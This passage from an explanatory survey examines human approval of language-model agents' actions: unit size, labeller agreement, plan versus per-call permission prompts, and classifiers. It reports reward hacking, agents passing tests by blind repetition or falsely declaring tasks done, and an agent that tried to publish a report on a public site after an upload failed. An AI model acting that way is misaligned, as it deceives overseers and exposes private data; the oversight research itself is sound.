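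Nobody appears to have published a direct test of decoupled approval since 2020, or a trial with human supervisors. In the nearest later experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on a frozen model's decisions, and reward hacking returned. They call that source of approval conceptually related to decoupled approval, but it scored the summaries the agent had actually written, by their outcomes. They also say decoupled approval rests on stronger assumptions than MONA. Heath's camera world experiments did not include a decoupled version. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) takes a different approach to tampering, based on the older idea that an agent should choose actions that serve its current objective without changing that objective.

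## Steps, tool calls and plans in language-model agents

The designer of a language-model agent faces the same choice of action space as the designer of the robot arm. The agent produces text, including tool calls, which are requests to run another program, for example to read a file or click a button. Suppose a company asks the agent to find out why its online shop charges sales tax twice and to fix the fault. A supervisor could judge the agent's work in units of very different sizes.

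| Unit | Example | What a supervisor could judge |
|---|---|---|
| Token (a word or part of one) | "tax" | almost nothing |
| Sentence | "The invoice module also adds tax." | whether it is true |
| Reasoning step | "Checkout has already added tax, so the invoice module should not." | whether it follows from the steps before it |
| Click | left click at (412, 380) | nothing without a picture of the screen |
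| Tool call | run the tests in the billing folder | whether it is safe and makes sense now |
| Plan | find both places that add tax, remove one, run the tests, ask a colleague to review the change | whether the approach is right, but not how the agent will carry it out |
| Whole run | the finished repair | whether the shop now charges the right amount |

Tokens are poor units for approval feedback for much the same reasons as motor commands. Replacing one token with another often changes little, and the value of a token such as "tax" depends on words the agent has not yet written. A model also produces tokens far faster than anyone could rate them.

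### Why people compare whole responses

Chatbot developers therefore usually ask people to judge complete responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labellers read two responses to the same request and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices, as with Christiano and colleagues' video clips, and the language model then trains on the reward model's scores.

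One comparison covers hundreds of tokens, which saves the labellers a lot of work, but the training algorithm still has to determine which tokens led to the score. If a response diagnoses the tax fault correctly but then recommends deleting the wrong function, it may get a single low score that doesn't distinguish the good diagnosis from the bad advice.

Chai, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *MA-RLHF*, tried to make this easier for the algorithm by grouping consecutive tokens into macro actions. These are options in the sense of Sutton, Precup and Singh, the same idea as the robot arm's skills. The language model still chooses one token at a time, so the probability of a macro action ω with tokens a₁ to a_n is the product

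π(ω | s) = π(a₁ | s) × π(a₂ | s, a₁) × … × π(a_n | s, a₁, …, a_(n−1)).

During training, the algorithm estimates one advantage for each group of tokens and makes all the tokens in the group more or less likely together. Suppose a 300-token response is scored at the end, and the credit shrinks by 5% each time the algorithm passes it back by one decision. If each token is a decision, the first token receives about 0.00002% of the credit. If the algorithm groups the tokens in fives, there are 60 decisions, and the first group receives about 5%.

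A group can end after a fixed or random number of tokens, at the end of a grammatical phrase, or just before a token to which the model assigns low probability. The method is ordinary token-level RLHF when each group is one token, and approaches methods that treat the response as one decision when one group covers the whole response.

Chai and colleagues tested models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on summaries, dialogue, question answering and programming. Their method reached the same reward scores as ordinary RLHF in roughly half the training time. They report gains of up to 30% in summarization and programming, 18% in dialogue and 8% in question answering. The scores came largely from reward models, and the human evaluation of the text tasks used only 50 examples per task.

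The labellers compared whole responses in both cases, so these gains do not show that people judge larger units better. Fixed-length groups worked best, although they can begin and end in the middle of a phrase. Five consecutive tokens might read "module also adds tax to", which nobody could sensibly approve or reject. A unit that suits a learning algorithm may therefore be useless to a supervisor, and a designer can choose the units for training and approval separately.

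### One step on each line

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) applied human labels to a smaller unit, the single step of a mathematical solution. The researchers trained a language model to write each step on its own line, and labellers rated each line as positive, negative or neutral. The line breaks marked where one action ended and the next began, which people labelling robot movements for RT-H found hard to decide. A reward model trained on these labels picked out correct solutions better than one trained only on final answers.

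Mathematics suits this method because a reader can check each line against the lines above it. But a correct line may not help solve the problem, so labeling it correct is a weaker judgment than approving it.

Later researchers replaced many of the human labels with automatic ones. In *Math-Shepherd* (2024), the model finishes the solution several times from each step, and the step's score depends on how often the answer is right. This reduces human labelling, but it resembles one of the sources of approval listed in MONA, letting the agent finish the task itself, so a step can score well for reasons nobody has examined. Researchers have also extended step-level scoring from mathematics to agents that use websites. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes another variant, AgentRx, which looks for the critical step in a failed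 run and assigns it one of nine causes.

### What labellers agree on

If two people give different labels to the same action, at least one of the labels is a poor guide for training. Researchers usually correct the rate of agreement for chance, for example with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate and p_e the rate one would expect if the labellers answered independently. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to more than two labellers. None of them measures accuracy, since labellers can agree on a mistake.

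The highest agreement figure, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.933, comes from *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026). Seven annotators sorted 200 actions of programming agents by purpose: exploring the code, changing it, checking the result, or organising the work. Two of the annotators were language models, so the figure doesn't measure agreement between people alone. The annotators were also judging what the agent was doing, and two engineers can agree that an agent is running tests but disagree about whether it should have run them yet.

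In *AURA-EVAL*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) studied a judgement closer to approval. They cut off recordings of agents at a point where a mistake could do harm and had a language model write the next thought and action. Three people labelled each of 84 actions as safe or unsafe, with agreement of 0.759 by Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement was lower, at 0.512, on how far the agent's reasoning recognised the risk. The safety label refers to a written account of the risk in each scenario, but a supervisor in ordinary use would have to work out the risk unaided. An action can also be safe but useless, such as repeatedly reading the same file.

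Rosset and colleagues studied whole runs by agents that use a web browser. Their annotators gave an outcome label, which records whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and a process label, which records how well the agent worked. The process score is

points earned / points available,

added up over a list of criteria for the task. Obstacles outside the agent's control do not count against it. If the agent finds the right product and a login page then blocks the purchase, it can earn full marks for process although the outcome is a failure.

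Rosset and colleagues had at least two annotators label each of 106 runs. Before seeing any automatic verdict, the annotators disagreed about the outcome of 22 runs (kappa 0.57) and the process of 29 (kappa 0.45). Kappa for process was 0.36 when the researchers instead counted annotators' process scores of 0.8 or more as successes. They conclude that process is inherently more subjective than outcome. A difference of seven runs could easily arise by chance, but their automatic verifier also agreed with people less on process than on outcome, both in this set and in another of 140 runs.

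| What the labels describe | Agreement between people | Agreement between an automatic judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of one action (Sahoo and colleagues) | κ = 0.933, with two language models among the seven annotators | 93.8% match with the annotators' consensus |
| Safety of one action (Shang and colleagues) | α = 0.759 | 78.6% match |
| Outcome of a whole run (Rosset and colleagues) | κ = 0.57 | κ = 0.64 and 0.58 in two sets of runs |
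| Process of a whole run (Rosset and colleagues) | κ = 0.45 or 0.36, depending on the measure | κ = 0.59 and 0.43 in the same two sets |

### Are single steps easier to judge?

The lower agreement on process does not show that single steps are harder to judge than whole runs. The process label summarizes everything the agent did, and annotators had to read the whole run to give it. They were not asked to judge individual steps, such as a particular click.

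This evidence counts against the assumption that people become more reliable when they look at how the agent worked. An outcome often leaves something definite to check, such as whether the item is in the basket. Judging the process requires an opinion about what a competent agent would have done, and approving a single step requires the same kind of opinion plus a forecast. The higher figure for action safety does not settle the matter, because the two studies used different tasks and questions.

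One of Rosset's annotators reviewed an agent that had been asked to find the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set all the filters correctly, so the annotator was inclined to pass it, but a cheaper car was visible in the results. The annotator concluded that "a workflow can look methodical and still fail on the final selection step". After reading the verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 34 of their outcome labels, 31 of them from success to failure. A supervisor could have correctly approved each filter and still rejected the final choice.

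Outcomes can be hard to judge. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had three people label every run of agents working on websites, phones and desktop computers, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. This took about 800 hours and produced 1,019 labelled runs, or about 47 minutes of human work for each run they kept. On the 284 hardest runs, most of which had divided the annotators, the best of 27 automatic judges was right less than 70% of the time. The judges typically erred by marking a failed run as successful when the agent had declared the task complete.

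Reliable outcome labels can also reward poor work. Sahoo and colleagues compared 1,136 successful repairs of software faults with other successful repairs of the same faults, and classified 10.7% as "lucky passes". These included cases where the agent repeated similar edits until the tests happened to pass, and cases where it repaired only part of the fault and the tests did not cover the rest. The agent in the tax example might correct domestic orders, leave foreign ones wrong, and still pass every test. The category is somewhat too broad, since 15 of the 122 lucky passes were valid but unusual repairs. But if a supervisor judges only the outcome, training will reinforce blind repetition as strongly as careful diagnosis.

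Smaller steps can expose poor methods that can't be seen from the outcome alone and, with MONA, can remove the reward for tricks that span several steps. The argument for smaller steps therefore doesn't depend on people judging them more consistently.

### Approving each call or approving a plan

Programming agents already ask people to approve both individual actions and whole plans. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asked by default before every file change and shell command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code can also present a plan for approval.

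Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. These rates do not measure accuracy. Most commands are probably harmless, so approving 97% of them could be correct. People may reject a plan because it is wrong, because they prefer another approach, or because they have only now realised what they want. Users also typically review a plan before much work has been done, when changing course is easy.

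The rejection rates limit how much the agent can learn from an answer, because an answer cannot carry more information than the uncertainty about what it will be. The limit is 0.19 bits per answer at a 3% rejection rate and 0.96 bits at 39%. The answers to thirty prompts could together carry more information than the answer to one plan, but only if people read the prompts.

The same announcement reports the controlled experiment that Willison quotes, in which 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command. The testers worked on a programming task in an environment set up for the study. The researchers replaced the text of one ordinary prompt with the dangerous command, without running it. Testers refused it about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They also had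 no code of their own to lose, so owners of real projects might be more careful.

Suppose one command in a hundred is dangerous, and users refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands and 3% of all commands. A user's approval then raises the chance that a command is safe from 99% to only 99.1%, which gives the agent almost no information about whether the command is safe.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The company had an interest in the result, and the experiment did not include plans.

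No controlled user study of plan approval appears to exist. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) comes closest. Its participants all supervise the same simulated day of an assistant's work. In one condition, they approve or deny every action. In another, a model decides some actions and leaves the rest to the participant. In the last, participants set four rules before the agent starts, and the rules determine whether an action runs, stops or needs approval. Users consent to both rules and plans before the agent acts, but a rule covers a kind of action wherever it occurs, while a plan covers a particular sequence of actions. A direct test would put the same dangerous step in a plan and in a series of approval prompts, and count how many people noticed it in each.

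A person who reviews an agent's plan can miss what the agent will do if the plan fails. Inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier blocked it. Someone who had approved "upload the report" would have had no chance to object to the second attempt. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners and a follow-up survey, recommends that permission systems keep their boundaries in place when an agent changes its plan. Its participants also cared about whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened.

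Permission given in advance can also make agents less careful. In one of Shang and colleagues' scenarios, models stopped to check before sharing customers' personal data outside the company. When the researchers changed the scenario so that the user had authorized the sharing beforehand and was no longer available, the models went ahead and shared the same data.

Per-call approval can let through actions that are harmful only in combination. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For example, copying customer records into a test folder may be acceptable, and so may publishing the folder, but doing both exposes the records. A person who approves the two calls an hour apart can easily miss the connection. A plan that listed both would let the person review them together.

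A product can combine plan-level and call-level approval by asking for approval of the plan, letting routine calls run, and asking again when the agent leaves the plan or is about to do something irreversible. This follows the same reasoning as MONA's rules for step size. It also reduces the number of approval prompts, though nobody has shown how much this would restore people's attention.

### From consent to training feedback

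When someone presses "Allow", the agent runs the command. The agent does not learn from this unless the developer records the command, the circumstances and the answer, and later trains on them. Training may require separate permission. For an analysis of real sessions, Anthropic used only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data for training and analysis.

Human approval is questionable training data. Of the 1,053 testers, 910 approved the dangerous command. If a developer trained an agent on their answers, 86% of the labels would mark the command as good.

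Users answer a permission prompt by deciding whether an action may go ahead, but give approval feedback by ranking the action against the alternatives. A user might allow the agent to read every file in the billing folder, one after another, while thinking that it should have searched for the word "tax". They would choose "Allow" for either action, so their answer wouldn't show which one they preferred.

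Finally, users often turn off approval prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either turned off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Recorded answers would therefore come mostly from people who kept the prompts on, and would cover the commands they had not exempted. To get usable feedback, a developer could instead pick a few recorded actions at random and ask people, when they are not busy with other work, to compare each with an alternative.

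### Clicks and named commands

The interface an agent acts through also determines what a supervisor can judge. An agent that works through the screen might propose a left click at (412, 380). The same coordinates could fall on "Save" on one screen and "Delete" on the next, so the supervisor needs a current screenshot to find the point on, and has to know what the button there does.

*CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a second way to operate 16 desktop applications. An agent can issue commands as well as click, and both affect the same open project. In a 3D graphics program, for example, the command `export_scene_to_gltf` could replace a series of clicks through menus, and its name identifies the action and the file format. The researchers obtained some commands from the applications and had a programming agent write others.

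After training on runs that mixed clicks and commands, a model with 9 billion parameters succeeded 16.8 percentage points more often on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, than when it used the screen alone, and it took 57% fewer steps. At that rate, a task of 60 clicks would need about 26 actions, and a supervisor who spent five seconds on each would review them all in a little over two minutes instead of five. The experiments measured success and efficiency, but not how much more accurately people would judge the named actions.

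A command also hides details that a click would show. A supervisor who follows the clicks can see the export window and its settings, while someone who reads only the command's name has to trust that the program does what the name suggests. But watching a screen is tiring. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research in which overseeing screen-based agents helped people avoid manipulative interfaces but narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

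Some commands have names that give little indication of what they will do. `python fix.py` runs whatever code is in the file, which might correct a tax calculation or delete an order database. Anthropic found that 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let general-purpose interpreters such as Python run without an approval prompt, which is practically the same as allowing any command.

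Even an exact command can be ambiguous without context. `git push` sends code to a shared repository, which is routine if the repository is private and a leak if it is public. When the safety company Apollo Research found attacks that got past Anthropic's classifier, Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the environment, including whether a repository was public. On a separate set of attacks, the updated classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. An approval prompt could give a person the same information by showing "publish the tax repair to a public website" instead of `git push`.
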